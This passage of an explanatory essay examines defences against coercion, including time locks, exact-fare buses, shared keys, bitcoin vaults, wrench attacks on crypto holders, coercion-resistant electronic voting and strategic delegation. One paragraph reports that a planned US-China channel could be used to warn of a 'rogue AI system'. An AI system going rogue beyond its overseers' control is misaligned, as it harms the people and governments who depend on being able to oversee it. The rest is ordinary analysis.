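Similar measures had less success in Florida. Convenience stores there posted notices that the clerk had little cash and that the rest was in a drop safe or time-release safe, but a 1988 study found that robbers were just as likely to rob them. Robbers may not believe such a notice, and even if it is true, they can still take the cash in the till. At the 7-Eleven chain, the average amount stolen fell below $100, and most robbers interviewed by researchers said they wouldn't take the risk for so little.

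A delay may make the robbers it fails to deter more dangerous to staff. Jakleen Abdelmalak, a pharmacist near Toronto whose shop was robbed twice in three days, worried that people desperate for drugs would come anyway and grow more agitated while they waited, according to INsauga's *New safes meant to prevent drug robberies won't stop everyone*.

### Buses without change

In the 1960s American bus drivers carried cash to make change, as much as $175 in Washington. Robberies and assaults of drivers increased fivefold nationwide between 1963 and 1968, according to *Robbery and Assault of Bus Drivers*. In May 1968 a passenger shot and killed the Washington driver John Earl Talley in an attempted robbery. His colleagues then refused to carry change at night.

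The city responded by having drivers give scrip, a paper coupon, instead of change. The driver sealed the fare in an envelope and dropped it into a locked box he could not open. The passenger could exchange the coupon for money at one of the bus company's offices but could not pay another fare with it, since that would have made coupons as attractive to thieves as cash. The system began on June 11 for night buses and August 4 for all buses.

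Robbers held up drivers 479 times in the year to April 1968. From June to October they committed only four robberies connected with the buses, according to the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Commission's *The Scrip System of the D.C. Transit System* (1970). The commission had no doubt that scrip was the reason, but by its own dates the robberies stopped right after the night of Talley's murder, more than three weeks before the first coupon was issued. Daytime drivers still carried cash until August, and daytime robberies had been at least as common as those at night.

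One possible explanation comes from New York. In 1965 the city put many more police on the subway at night, and for about eight months serious crime fell during the day as well. Chaiken, Lawless and Stevenson (1974), in *The Impact of Police Activity on Crime*, called this a "phantom effect" and thought criminals had misunderstood when the extra police were on duty. Washington's robbers may likewise have assumed that no driver carried cash anymore.

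Results from other cities make it much more plausible that the fare system itself reduced robberies. New York's bus robberies reached 67 a month just before exact fares began in August 1969, and never exceeded 7 a month afterward. In 15 cities that introduced exact fares, monthly bus robberies fell by an average of 98 percent. Drivers still faced violence from people who weren't after money. In Oakland, which also used exact fares, passengers physically assaulted drivers 25 times in the first four months of 1974.

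### Where the robbers went

In Washington, some robbers looked for the money elsewhere. Two men stopped a driver on his way to hand in his receipts and took his cash box containing $44, but missed nearly $100 in his pocket. Others robbed two employees of $1,400 they had collected from a shop selling bus tokens. Public libraries stopped selling tokens, partly because librarians feared the cash would attract thieves.

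*Displacement* is a coercer's move to another target, or to another demand that can still be met. In New York, some robbers seem to have moved from buses to the subway after buses began requiring exact fares, since the growth in subway robberies rose from 46 percent a year to 92 percent. Chaiken and colleagues thought that subway robberies were returning to their long-run trend of 56 percent growth a year, after falling below it when robbing buses became popular in 1968 and some robbers left the subway. The increase on the subway was only a fraction of the decrease on the buses, so most bus robberies did not move there.

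If robbers switch to other targets, a precaution that benefits the bus company may not be worthwhile for society. Danzig, an analyst cited by Chaiken and colleagues, pointed out that a manager responsible for buses, taxis and subways together might never have agreed to exact fares. The evidence on how often robbers switch is mixed. Australian robbers told interviewers that they would look for other premises if their usual targets became harder to rob, but Clarke found no sign that robberies had shifted between banks and other businesses in Victoria.

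### Waiting until the lock opens

A robber who knows when a time lock opens can arrive at that hour, when the cashier is able to comply, so the lock protects the money only overnight. The robber can also take hostages the evening before and hold them until morning. This is riskier than a two-minute robbery and requires accomplices, but people outside may not know that anything is wrong. Waiting endangers the robber only if someone is likely to interrupt him.

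In December 2004 a gang in Belfast took over the homes of two Northern Bank officials on a Sunday night and held their families. The two men went to work on Monday as usual and, after closing time, helped the gang remove about £26.5 million. The gang waited until the men could comply, and it threatened both of them at the same time.

Varying the delay or the opening hour makes such a crime harder to plan but does not prevent it, because a gang with hostages can usually wait a little longer. To do that, the bank has to ensure that the officials whose families are in danger cannot open the vault in the morning either.

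### Dividing the key

The owner of a safe with Sargent's two-lock design of 1868 could set it so that either lock would open the safe if the other broke down, or so that both had to be open. This choice affects how well the safe resists a robber who threatens the people who know the combinations. Suppose there are two such people, one for each lock, and each would yield with probability 20 percent, independently of the other. If either can open the safe, the robber succeeds unless both refuse, so his chance is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36 percent. If both are needed, his chance is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, and if three people are needed, it falls to 0.8 percent.

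Three holders would deter the robber in the first example, who needed at least a 9.5 percent chance of success, but not the sender of low-effort threats, whose threshold was 0.2 percent. A fourth holder would lower the chance to 0.16 percent, just below the sender's threshold.

Each additional holder is also another person who may die or lose a key. In the table below, each holder has a 5 percent chance of being unavailable when the owner needs to open the safe.

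| Who must agree | Coercer obtains enough keys | Owner is locked out |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 20% | 5% |
| Either of two | 36% | 0.25% |
| Both of two | 4% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.8% | 14.3% |

Requiring any two of three holders is a popular compromise, but with these figures it gives the robber slightly more than the 9.5 percent he needs. The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a digital key this way in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). The key is the height at which a sloping line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Any two holders can work out the line, and so the key, from their points, but one holder alone learns nothing about the key because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height.

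The low percentages all assume that the holders decide independently, which may not be true when a single threat is made against everyone. If a coercer threatens to poison a city's water, all three holders have the same reason to give in. Suppose one threat in ten is so terrible that every holder yields, and otherwise each independently yields one time in nine. Any given holder still yields 20 percent of the time overall, but the chance that all three yield is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10.1 percent, instead of 0.8 percent. Adding holders would never bring it below 10 percent.

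Holders can also influence one another. Someone who hears that two colleagues have yielded may see no point in letting his family suffer when his is the last key protecting the vault. Or each may hand over his key because he is sure somebody else will refuse.

Coercion is harder when the coercer doesn't know whom to threaten. Schelling noted that rotating watchmen and police officers, or assigning them in random pairs, protects them from threats and also makes them harder to bribe. A gang that wants to seize a guard's family on Sunday has to know who will be on duty on Monday.

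### Locks made of mathematics

In *Time-lock Puzzles and Timed-release Crypto* (1996), the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed a time lock that needs no vault. The person who sets the puzzle multiplies two large secret primes to get a number *n*. The solver takes a starting number and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. The last remainder unlocks the message. Each squaring needs the result of the one before it, so a thousand computers sharing the work would be no faster than one.

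With the primes 11 and 23, *n* is 253. If the starting number is 2, ten squarings give the remainders 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by 10 × 22 leaves 144, and 2 to the power 144 gives the same remainder, 71. The shortcut saves little here, but it would replace a trillion squarings with a calculation that takes a moment.

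Anyone who keeps the primes therefore has an override, and a coercer can demand them. If the owner destroys them, he has to do the squarings like everyone else, and how long that takes depends on his computer. Rivest published a puzzle in 1999 that he expected to take about 35 years, and Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. Also unlike a bank vault, the puzzle can be copied, so a thief can solve it at home. He then doesn't need the owner's cooperation, and the delay protects the owner's valuables only if the owner can move them before the thief finishes.

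Cryptocurrencies offer a more useful kind of delay because the computers that maintain the shared ledger of payments can enforce it. Bitcoin lets an owner lock coins until a certain date, and the network rejects any earlier attempt to spend them, even with the right key. Like a time lock without an override, this also prevents the owner from using the coins in an emergency.

In *Bitcoin Covenants* (2016), Malte Möser, Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer proposed a more flexible design, which they called a vault. The owner announces a withdrawal and must then wait, perhaps for a day. During that time, a separate recovery key can cancel the withdrawal and return the coins to safety. If a hacker steals the ordinary key, the owner sees the withdrawal and stops it. A kidnapper is harder to stop, because he can hold the owner until the wait is over and make him hand over the recovery key as well. To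 protect against kidnapping, someone else must hold the recovery key and be willing to use it while the owner is a hostage.

An extortionist can force someone to reveal a password. In *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* (2012), Hristo Bojinov and colleagues tried to create one that its user couldn't reveal. Volunteers played a computer game for 30 to 45 minutes, pressing keys to intercept falling circles. Most of the circles followed a hidden sequence of 30 key presses. The players got better at that sequence without noticing it and could hardly recognize it afterward. To log in, a person plays the game again, and the computer checks whether he does better on his own sequence than on unfamiliar ones.

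A robber cannot beat such a password out of anyone, but he can force the person to come and enter it by playing the game. Bojinov and colleagues therefore meant the method for places where users have to appear in person, such as a guarded entrance. The guard has to prevent people from using the password under duress.

### Attacks on cryptocurrency holders

Someone who keeps cryptocurrency on his own device is much like a banker in the 1860s who knew the combination. A robber can force him to transfer a fortune in minutes, and no bank can reverse the payment. People in the industry call this a "wrench attack", after a joke that anyone with a cheap wrench can get past the best encryption. Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues (2024) carried out the first comprehensive study of such attacks and concluded that they make the usual digital precautions much less effective.

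Known attacks have become more frequent. The *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* by CertiK, a firm that audits cryptocurrency software, documents 72 verified cases in 2025, 75 percent more than the year before. Kidnapping was the most common method. Jameson Lopp, who has kept his own list for about a decade, recorded around 70 cases for 2025, according to The Block's *'A record year for wrench attacks'* (2026). CertiK found 52 cases in the first half of 2026, up from 39 in the same months of 2025, according to The Record's *'Wrench' attacks against crypto holders appear to be on the rise* (2026).

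France accounted for 33 of those 52 cases. CertiK (2026) put the total of recorded losses and ransom demands at about $124.1 million, up from $10.5 million a year earlier. A few very large demands can make up most of such a total, even if no one paid them. Many victims never come forward, so both the amounts and the case count are incomplete.

It isn't possible to tell from these totals whether vaults help, because there appears to be no comparison of holders who use enforced delays with equally wealthy and visible holders who don't. There is reason to doubt that vaults have deterred many attackers so far, since an attacker usually can't tell who has one. The spending rules on a bitcoin are generally hidden until someone spends it. Suppose one holder in twenty uses a vault and can't give in, and 80 percent of the others would. The chance that a given victim gives in then falls only from 80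 to 76 percent, which will hardly discourage an attacker. The few holders with vaults are about as likely as anyone else to be kidnapped, and less able to pay for their release.

A holder could solve this by publicly proving that his coins are locked, but that would also reveal that he is rich. Locking his own coins also wouldn't stop attackers from demanding the money from someone else. In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of the wallet maker Ledger, cut off one of his fingers and sent their ransom demand to a business partner.

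The security experts The Block consulted advised prominent holders to keep a low profile, split up their funds and plan what to do if someone attacks them. If the funds are split up, the victim still has something to hand over, but the attacker may leave with a smaller sum.

### Acting before the threat

Every lock described so far opens eventually, and coercers can wait, gather the keyholders or look for an override. They can't prevent an act that the target has already completed, such as the traffic officer writing a numbered ticket. Schelling noted that many universities protect their teachers in the same way, by forbidding them to change a grade once they have recorded it. A student would gain nothing by threatening a lecturer after she enters the grade, but could still threaten her beforehand.

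Sometimes the target can't finish the act before the coercer finds out. Schelling suggested hurrying through a first stage that commits the target to the rest. For example, a city that wants to demolish a gang's clubhouse could take off the roof at dawn, before the gang can threaten anyone. The target could also proceed in steps so small that none seems to justify the coercer's one large act of retaliation.

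A target can also eliminate the option that a coercer would push it toward. Schelling gave the example of a legislature voting on several proposals in turn. A member who fears being pressed into accepting his second choice may be able to vote it down early. That leaves only his first and third choices, and he prefers the first so strongly that nobody will bother to threaten him.

If the coercer wants an object, its holder can make conceding impossible by destroying it. Nobody can force an agency to hand over a list of informants that it has already shredded. Schelling observed that if two countries want to keep an island out of military use, they may have to destroy its usefulness, because neither can rely on the other's promise. After that, neither has a reason to threaten the other for it.

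An owner who destroys an asset loses it for certain to avoid a threat that may never come. The earlier target, which had a 20 percent chance of facing a demand worth 100 and would pay, loses 20 on average. Destroying an asset worth 100 would lose the full 100, so destruction makes sense only if the owner values the asset at less than 20, or if the coercer would come back repeatedly or do great harm with what he got. Couriers avoid part of this loss by carrying banknotes in boxes that stain them with ink if a thief breaks in. The notes keep their value until then, but a robber may try to make the courier open the box properly.

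Destruction also has to be visible, or the coercer will threaten someone who has nothing left to give. Cryptocurrency owners can show it easily by sending coins to an address for which nobody could have a key, since the public ledger shows that the coins are beyond recovery. Destruction of documents or computer files is much harder to prove, because a coercer who has watched the owner delete one copy can still suspect there is another.

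## Cutting off messages and making compliance impossible to prove

An owner who can open his vault at any time may still be safe if extortionists cannot get a demand to him. Schelling noted that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home, and that a kidnapper cannot expect a ransom if he cannot contact the victim's friends or relatives. Another defense is to make the target unable to prove that he complied. In a secret election, a thug who tells a voter how to vote cannot check whether the voter obeyed.

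### Keeping demands from arriving

A coercer has to communicate both his threat and his demand. Schelling gave the example of a witness in custody. The witness may guess that gangsters will hurt him if he displeases them, but they can't make him give false testimony if they can't tell him what to say. Custody protects him less if they only want silence, since he can work that out without being told.

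Schelling made what he called a "perhaps impractical suggestion" that the law require the immediate confinement of all interested friends and relatives of a kidnapping victim. Nobody willing to pay would then receive the demand.

Such a law would have to be thorough. Suppose a kidnapper needs a 9.5 percent chance of success, like the robber in the earlier examples, and four out of five people who receive a ransom demand would pay it. If he has a 10 percent chance of getting a message to the victim's only relative, his chance of being paid is 8 percent, so he doesn't attempt the kidnapping. If there are five relatives and he has the same chance of reaching each, the chance that at least one receives the demand and pays is about 34 percent.

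Families would also have a reason to hide kidnappings from the police, because relatives who reported one would be locked up. Freezing the relatives' assets instead would stop them from paying but still let them talk.

Being hard to reach can also help the side making the demands. A firm that hires a collection agency can send messages to its debtors without hearing their pleas or threats. A debtor hoping for pity has to plead with an agency employee, who may have no authority to forgive the debt.

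Schelling thought that outsiders are better at suppressing riots for a similar reason. Rioters can intimidate local policemen, who will have to live among them afterward. He advised soldiers facing a riot to keep moving, catch nobody's eye and not blush at jeers, so that the rioters can see that no message is getting through. In Detroit in 1943, federal troops quelled a race riot after the local police had failed, but this is weak evidence for his explanation, since the troops may also have succeeded because they had more men and weapons.

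### Why the target has to be unreachable beforehand

Suppose an extortionist plans to hide a bomb in a building. It will go off at noon unless the owner pays him to disarm it. If he knows the day before that he won't be able to contact the owner, he has no reason to plant it. But if the owner cuts the telephone line at eleven, when the bomb is already in place, it will still go off.

A kidnapper who discovers too late that he can't reach the family is in a similar position. He gets no reply and can't tell whether the family has refused to pay or never received his letter. In the kidnapping game described earlier, silence endangers the hostage as much as a refusal does.

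Schelling warned that a coercer who wrongly believes his threat has arrived may feel obliged to carry it out, which leaves both sides worse off. A target should therefore make sure the coercer knows he can't be reached. Someone who secretly ignores his mail does not deter threats and may be punished for failing to meet a demand he never read.

Failing to receive a message can sometimes help even at the last moment. Schelling described a motorist who avoids looking at the policeman directing traffic and takes a right of way he doesn't deserve. If he had clearly seen the signal and ignored it, the policeman would have to give him a ticket. Because he didn't look, the policeman may consider him merely stupid and let him go. This works because the policeman wants to punish defiance, so it wouldn't work on a kidnapper who wants money.

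### How coercers get around a closed channel

A coercer who cannot reach the target privately can make his demand in public. In 1995 Theodore Kaczynski, who had been attacking Americans with bombs since 1978, wrote to newspapers offering to stop killing if they published his essay. The Washington Post printed it that September, splitting the cost with The New York Times. Kaczynski's brother recognized the ideas and style, and the FBI arrested Kaczynski the following spring.

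As his capture shows, publicity is risky for a coercer. Schelling considered it fortunate that extortionists usually have to identify themselves and communicate openly. Extortion would otherwise be a tempting career, since by his hasty calculation an ordinary high-school graduate could destroy a hundred times the value he could produce in a year. If going public raises the robber's cost of making a threat from 5 to 25, his threshold rises from 9.5 to about 29 percent. A blackmailer who publishes his demand may also reveal the secret he wanted to be paid to keep.

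Coercers can avoid some of this risk by using intermediaries. A kidnapper who can't reach the relatives because they are locked up can write to an employer, a priest or a journalist, as the kidnappers of Ledger's co-founder wrote to his business partner. Intermediaries may also come forward on their own, out of sympathy or for a fee. To stay unreachable, a target has to convince the coercer that none of these people would pass on a demand. A private person may manage this for a few weeks, but a government or a large company hardly can, because strangers need to contact it every day.

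### Complying without being able to prove it

Suppose a target will suffer harm *H* with probability *x* if it defies the coercer and with probability *y* if it complies. Complying spares it an average loss of

(*x* − *y*) × *H*

so it has a reason to comply only if this is greater than *D*, the loss from conceding. If the coercer cannot tell compliance from defiance, *x* and *y* are equal. The target then gains nothing by complying, however terrible the threat.

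When a threat is large, even a little information about how someone voted can make it effective. Suppose a voter would lose 20 by voting against her conscience and faces a threatened harm of 1,000. If the coercer can see her ballot and punishes nine out of ten defiant voters but no obedient ones, complying reduces her expected harm by 900. If he knows nothing about her vote, complying doesn't reduce it at all. If he can guess slightly better than chance, so that defiant voters run a 51 percent risk of punishment and obedient ones a 48 percent risk, complying reduces her expected harm by 30. That is more than the 20 she would lose, so she gives in.

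Making compliance impossible to prove works only for concessions that the coercer can't observe, such as a vote or a minister's private advice. It doesn't help a bank, because a robber can count the cash. Even when the concession is hidden, the coercer may tie his threat or bribe to something related that he can observe. Schelling noted that someone who bribes a voter may have to base the payment on whether the candidate wins, because he can't see how the voter voted.

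Such a bribe has little effect in a large electorate, because one vote is very unlikely to change the result, but it may work in a village. Suppose a landlord threatens to evict all 20 of his tenants if even one vote goes to the other side. If 19 of them obey, the last tenant's ballot decides whether they all keep their homes. Officials can prevent this by mixing ballots from many villages before counting them.

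### Why secrecy has to be compulsory

If voters were merely allowed to keep their votes secret, a coercer would order them to vote openly and punish anyone who didn't. Schelling therefore stressed that secrecy must be mandatory. If nobody can show his ballot, a coercer can't infer anything from a voter's failure to show it.

Some of the best evidence that this works comes from Chile. Until 1958, political parties supplied their own ballot papers, so landlords could easily tell how their farm workers voted. The economists Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson, in *Land and Power* (2008), compared election results before and after the state introduced a single official ballot. Before the reform, right-wing parties, which the landowners supported, did much better where many people depended on a landlord. Afterward the difference disappeared. A general change in political opinion would not explain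 why the shift was concentrated in those places.

Bribery in New York State seems to have changed form after the state adopted the secret ballot in 1890. Gary Cox and Morgan Kousser, in *Turnout and Rural Corruption* (1981), studied newspaper reports of electoral corruption. Before the reform, these mostly described parties paying people to vote for them. After it, more of them described parties paying their opponents' supporters to stay at home. A party could no longer check how a man had voted, but it could still see whether he had turned up.

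### Voting without a booth

Someone who votes on her own computer may have a coercer standing behind her. Many electronic voting systems also publish the encrypted ballots so that anyone can check the count. A coercer can easily use this list to check on a voter by giving her an encrypted vote to submit and seeing whether it appears.

Cryptographers first tried to make voting systems *receipt-free*, meaning that a voter cannot prove how she voted even if she wants to. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson, 2005) describes three ways around this. A coercer can make voters submit random ballots, which takes votes away from a party in a district where it is popular. He can also forbid people to vote, or take a voter's secret key and vote in her place. The paper calls a system *coercion-resistant* if the coercer cannot tell whether a voter has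 complied with any such demand.

In their design, each voter receives a secret number, called a credential, when she registers. The authorities publish an encrypted list of the valid credentials. To vote, she anonymously posts her encrypted choice together with her encrypted credential. The election servers later shuffle the ballots and compare the credentials with the list, without learning whose they are. The servers count only the ballots with valid credentials.

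If someone demands a voter's credential, she gives him a fake one. He can cast a vote with it but can't tell that the servers will discard that vote. She votes with her real credential when he isn't looking. The coercer can see how many ballots the servers discard, so other people have to post some invalid ballots to hide the one he cast.

Juels and colleagues assumed that a coercer cannot interfere with registration and that voters can post their ballots anonymously. They also excluded write-in candidates. If the full results are public, a coercer can order each voter to write in a different random string of letters and then look for it in the results. Ranked ballots have the same weakness. A coercer who only cares about first place among ten candidates can prescribe the order of the other nine, which gives him 362,880 patterns to assign to voters.

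Later researchers found gaps in systems of this kind. *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols* (2009) examined Civitas, a working system based on the design. If a dishonest official tells the coercer who has registered, the coercer can forbid people to register. According to *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), a survey of electronic voting, the original definition of coercion resistance seems to need a correction, and the procedure for discarding ballots may leak information to coercers.

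A simpler method is to let people vote repeatedly and count only the last vote, so a coerced voter can change hers later. Estonia, Norway and Utah have used this in elections, but *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) expresses doubt that it reduces coercion at all. A coercer can keep the voter's device, or stay with her, until the polls close.

At least one study has tested fake credentials with ordinary people. In *E-Vote Your Conscience*, Merino, Azhir and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 passersby in a Boston park for a mock election and gave 120 of them fake credentials as well as real ones. Of those 120, 96 percent understood what the fakes were for, but 10 percent voted with one by mistake. If coercers reach fewer than one voter in ten, mistakes at that rate could lose more votes than the fakes protect. But such mistakes would probably hurt all candidates about equally, whereas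 coercion favors one. The participants also voted soon after registering, so it is unclear how many would remember which credential was real a year later.

### Photographed ballots

A voter with a phone can photograph her marked ballot and send the picture to a coercer. This makes secrecy voluntary again, so he can treat a missing photograph as defiance. She may be able to fool him by photographing a ballot marked as he wishes, then telling officials she spoiled it and asking for another. But he can then demand a video of the ballot going into the box.

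Banning photographs of ballots helps only if officials can enforce the ban. Some voters also want to share pictures of their ballots for innocent reasons. In 2016 an American appeals court struck down New Hampshire's ban on sharing these pictures as a violation of free speech. The state could not point to any cases of vote buying or intimidation that involved such pictures.

Cameras threaten electronic systems as well. In the Boston trial, voters collected their credentials from a machine meant to stand in a private booth. For a real credential, the machine prints a code before the voter chooses and scans an envelope, then prints the rest, whereas for a fake, she scans the envelope first and the machine prints everything at once. The finished papers look the same, so only someone who watched the printing can tell them apart, and a video would let a coercer do that. Merino and colleagues therefore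 assumed that voters would have no electronic devices in the booth, and suggested that officials could make them leave their phones in a locker.

### Hotlines and the price of silence

Cutting off communication also stops messages that the target would want to receive. A post on the LessWrong forum, *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, describes two parachutists who have landed far apart and need to meet. One breaks his radio so that it can send but not receive, announces where he is and waits while the other does all the climbing. A commenter objected that someone who tried this in real life might also break the transmitter, or might describe the wrong hill and never hear that his partner couldn't find it.

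Governments facing the gravest threats have usually wanted more communication. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive, and in 1963 the two governments set up a direct teletype link. President Johnson used it in June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship during the Arab-Israeli war. He told Soviet leaders that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship, so that they would not mistake the flights for an intervention in the war.

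The United States and China announced a similar channel for AI incidents in September 2026, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments confirming it. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, the two countries might use the channel to warn each other about a rogue AI system or to explain that an autonomous system's action was not an attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

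Whether a target should keep such a channel despite the risk of extortion depends on what else it would miss without it. Suppose a government has a 10 percent chance each year of receiving a demand, and meeting it would mean a loss of 100 units. Cutting the line would prevent an average loss of at most 10 units a year, and less if coercers could make their demands publicly. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance each year of a false alarm that would do 10,000 units of damage unless someone corrected it over the line. Cutting the line would then add an average loss of 100 units a year. By contrast, a shopkeeper who hides from racketeers may miss only a few customers.

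Cutting off messages can also prevent a coercer from backing down. Schelling observed that once a threat has failed, but before the coercer carries it out, both sides have an interest in undoing his commitment. They may disagree about how to do so, and they can't settle it without talking. For example, a kidnapper who would now release his hostage for a tenth of the ransom can't offer to do so if he has no way to reach anyone.

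A government could try to keep receiving warnings while making demands less useful by having people with no power to concede answer the line. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expected the AI channel to need dedicated technical staff, who might fill this role. But Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Those leaders would then have to be reachable during the kind of crisis when an extortionist would most want to speak to them.

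## Negotiators and officials without authority to yield

In *delegation*, a target leaves the talking to an agent who, like a cashier whose vault is on a time lock, has no power to give the coercer what he wants. Technical staff who answer a hotline but cannot commit their government are one example.

Schelling gave the example of a buyer's agent whose board has authorized her to pay at most $16,000 for a house and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, he has to take $16,000 or lose the sale, even if the directors would have paid more. American trade negotiators are in the same position when a statute fixes their terms and Congress plainly won't reconvene in time to change it.

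A government can also avoid pressure over a decision by handing it to someone else. Schelling mentioned giving South Korean troops access to prisoner-of-war camps so that they could release prisoners on their own. In June 1953, during the armistice talks, South Korea released some 27,000 prisoners who did not want to return to the North. After that, the Americans could not easily give them back, whatever the other side threatened.

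Some agents resist pressure because their interests differ from those of the people they represent. A driver might pay a doubtful claim to be rid of it, but his insurance company expects to face many similar claimants, so it loses more than he would by giving in to one.

In all these cases, someone can still concede. The directors have the money, and Congress can change the law. Delegation protects against extortion only if the coercer can't reach the people with authority, or can't get a decision from them before his threat expires.

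### Instructions the coercer cannot see

A coercer who meets an agent can usually learn the agent's instructions only from the agent. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) concluded that a contract outsiders cannot see does not commit the person who wrote it, as long as everyone knows that the principal (the person the agent represents) can write a contract that makes the agent act as he wishes, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Because a secret instruction cannot influence the other side's behavior, the principal has no reason to give one that he would regret when the agent had to carry it out, and the other side can work this out.

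*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) illustrates the problem with two players dividing $6. The first offers the second either $1 or $5 and keeps the rest. If the second refuses, neither gets anything. The second would rather have $1 than nothing, so the first offers $1.

The second player can do better by sending a tough agent, who earns her fee only if she refuses $1 or accepts $5. If the first player can read the agent's contract, he offers $5. If he can't, she may be a weak agent, who earns her fee by accepting any offer. Offering $1 gets him $5 from a weak agent and nothing from a tough one, while offering $5 gets him $1 either way. He offers $1 if he thinks the chance that she is weak is above one in five.

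Koçkesen and Ok nevertheless thought that secret instructions could work if the first player can see that his opponent has hired somebody. Agents cost money, and nobody would pay one to accept $1 he could have accepted himself. The first player should conclude that the agent is tough, and offer $5. This reasoning is less convincing in extortion, because families and companies hire negotiators for many other reasons, such as experience or a cool head. A kidnapper who hears a professional on the line learns little about whether the negotiator can pay.

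The robber in the earlier calculations stayed away only if he was about 88 percent sure that a lock was genuine. He would have to be equally sure that an agent's orders were genuine, and orders are harder to inspect. A statute or a published regulation is more convincing than a private letter of instruction because the coercer can read it himself.

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, analyzed a game in which the players send agents under contracts that everyone can see. They showed that suitable contracts can make any efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody could gain without somebody else losing, the game's only equilibrium without empty threats. This kind of delegation can help coercers as well as targets, since an extortionist can send a collector with visible orders to burn down the shop if the owner doesn't pay.

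### When the principal can change the instructions

Even a visible contract is worth little if the parties can renegotiate it, as Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) explained in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*. To influence an opponent, a contract has to make someone act against his own interest at some point, for instance by refusing an offer he would rather accept. If that point arrives, he and the other party to the contract can both gain by changing it. If nothing prevents renegotiation, the opponent expects this and ignores the contract.

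They found an exception, which a simple bargain illustrates. A buyer can offer a seller either 1 or 3. The seller would accept either, so the buyer offers 1. Suppose instead that, before the offer, the seller signs a contract to pay an outsider 1 whenever he accepts an offer. Accepting 1 would then leave him with nothing, so he loses nothing by refusing it. The buyer has to offer 3, of which the seller keeps 2.

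The plan fails if the outsider can watch the bargaining. When the buyer offers 1, the outsider will get nothing if the seller refuses, so the seller and the outsider are both better off if the outsider halves his fee. The buyer foresees this and offers 1. But if the outsider cannot see the offers, he refuses to reduce his fee, because the seller would plead for a discount just as hard after an offer of 3, hoping to keep more of the money. The buyer then has to treat the contract as binding.

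This doesn't work in every game. Gerratana and Koçkesen gave an example in which an outsider who sees nothing doesn't help. They also described a 1988 model in which a firm signs a contract with a labor union to keep a competitor out of its market. The contract can survive even though the firm and the union could renegotiate it, because the firm later learns something about its own prospects that the union doesn't know.

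Even after announcing a contract publicly, the parties may secretly change it. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, found that the announcement can still commit the parties in some circumstances, depending on how the agents' best moves respond to one another and how each side's moves affect the other's principal.

For extortion, the exception suggests leaving the money with someone who cannot tell a real emergency from a false one. Suppose a wealthy family puts its savings in a trust and tells the trustee never to pay a ransom. If relatives sometimes stage their own kidnappings to get at the money, the trustee has good reason to ignore pleas. But real kidnappers can usually prove the kidnapping is real, as the men who held Ledger's co-founder did by cutting off his finger. The trustee then knows as much as the family does, and both may want to change the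 instructions.

Schelling thought that special institutions might arise to serve as the other party to such contracts. Their success would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating, which they would put at risk by making even one exception.

The coercer can also bypass the agent and seek out the principal. A board can stay out of reach by adjourning for the summer, which a head of government can't do.

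### Negotiators who answer to a parliament

Diplomats often tell each other that they would like to agree but could never get the deal past their parliament. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described this as a two-level game, in which a government bargains both with other governments and with the groups at home whose support it needs. Putnam quoted Robert Strauss, an American trade negotiator, as saying that he spent as much time negotiating with industry, labor and Congress as with his foreign partners.

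Putnam called the set of deals that would win approval at home the *win-set*. A small win-set strengthens a negotiator, because the other side has to offer something inside it or go without a deal. It also raises the chance that the two sides reach no deal.

Negotiators sometimes deliberately narrow the range of agreements their constituents would accept. Schelling described union officials who want a wage of $2 and expect an offer of $1.60. They persuade their members that the company could easily pay $2 and that only an incompetent negotiator would accept much less. The officials might then lose their jobs if they settled for $1.60. If the company can't in fact pay $2, the union's leaders may be unable to prevent a strike.

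Some officials within a government sometimes welcome pressure from abroad, however. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany promised extra economic stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy its country promised but had been losing the argument at home. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pretended to be reluctant but privately favored the stimulus. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder.

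An extortionist may find similar allies within the target. If some ministers already want to give up a disputed province, his threat gives them an argument for doing so. A target that appears unable to concede may be divided over whether it wants to remain so. Humphreys argued that internal disagreement helps a negotiator on issues where the two negotiators want different things, and that unity helps on issues where they want the same thing.

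The "Schelling conjecture" in political science holds that constraints at home strengthen a negotiator abroad. Tests of it have had mixed results. *Domestic and International Asymmetries in US-EU Trade Negotiations* (2000) attributes the European Union's frequent successes against the United States to the bargaining power that the EU's institutions give its negotiators. Haag (2022) also stressed internal constraints in trilogues, the informal meetings where the EU's institutions settle most of their laws. But studies of the Council, where member governments negotiate, have found some support for the conjecture in grand bargains and none in ordinary lawmaking.

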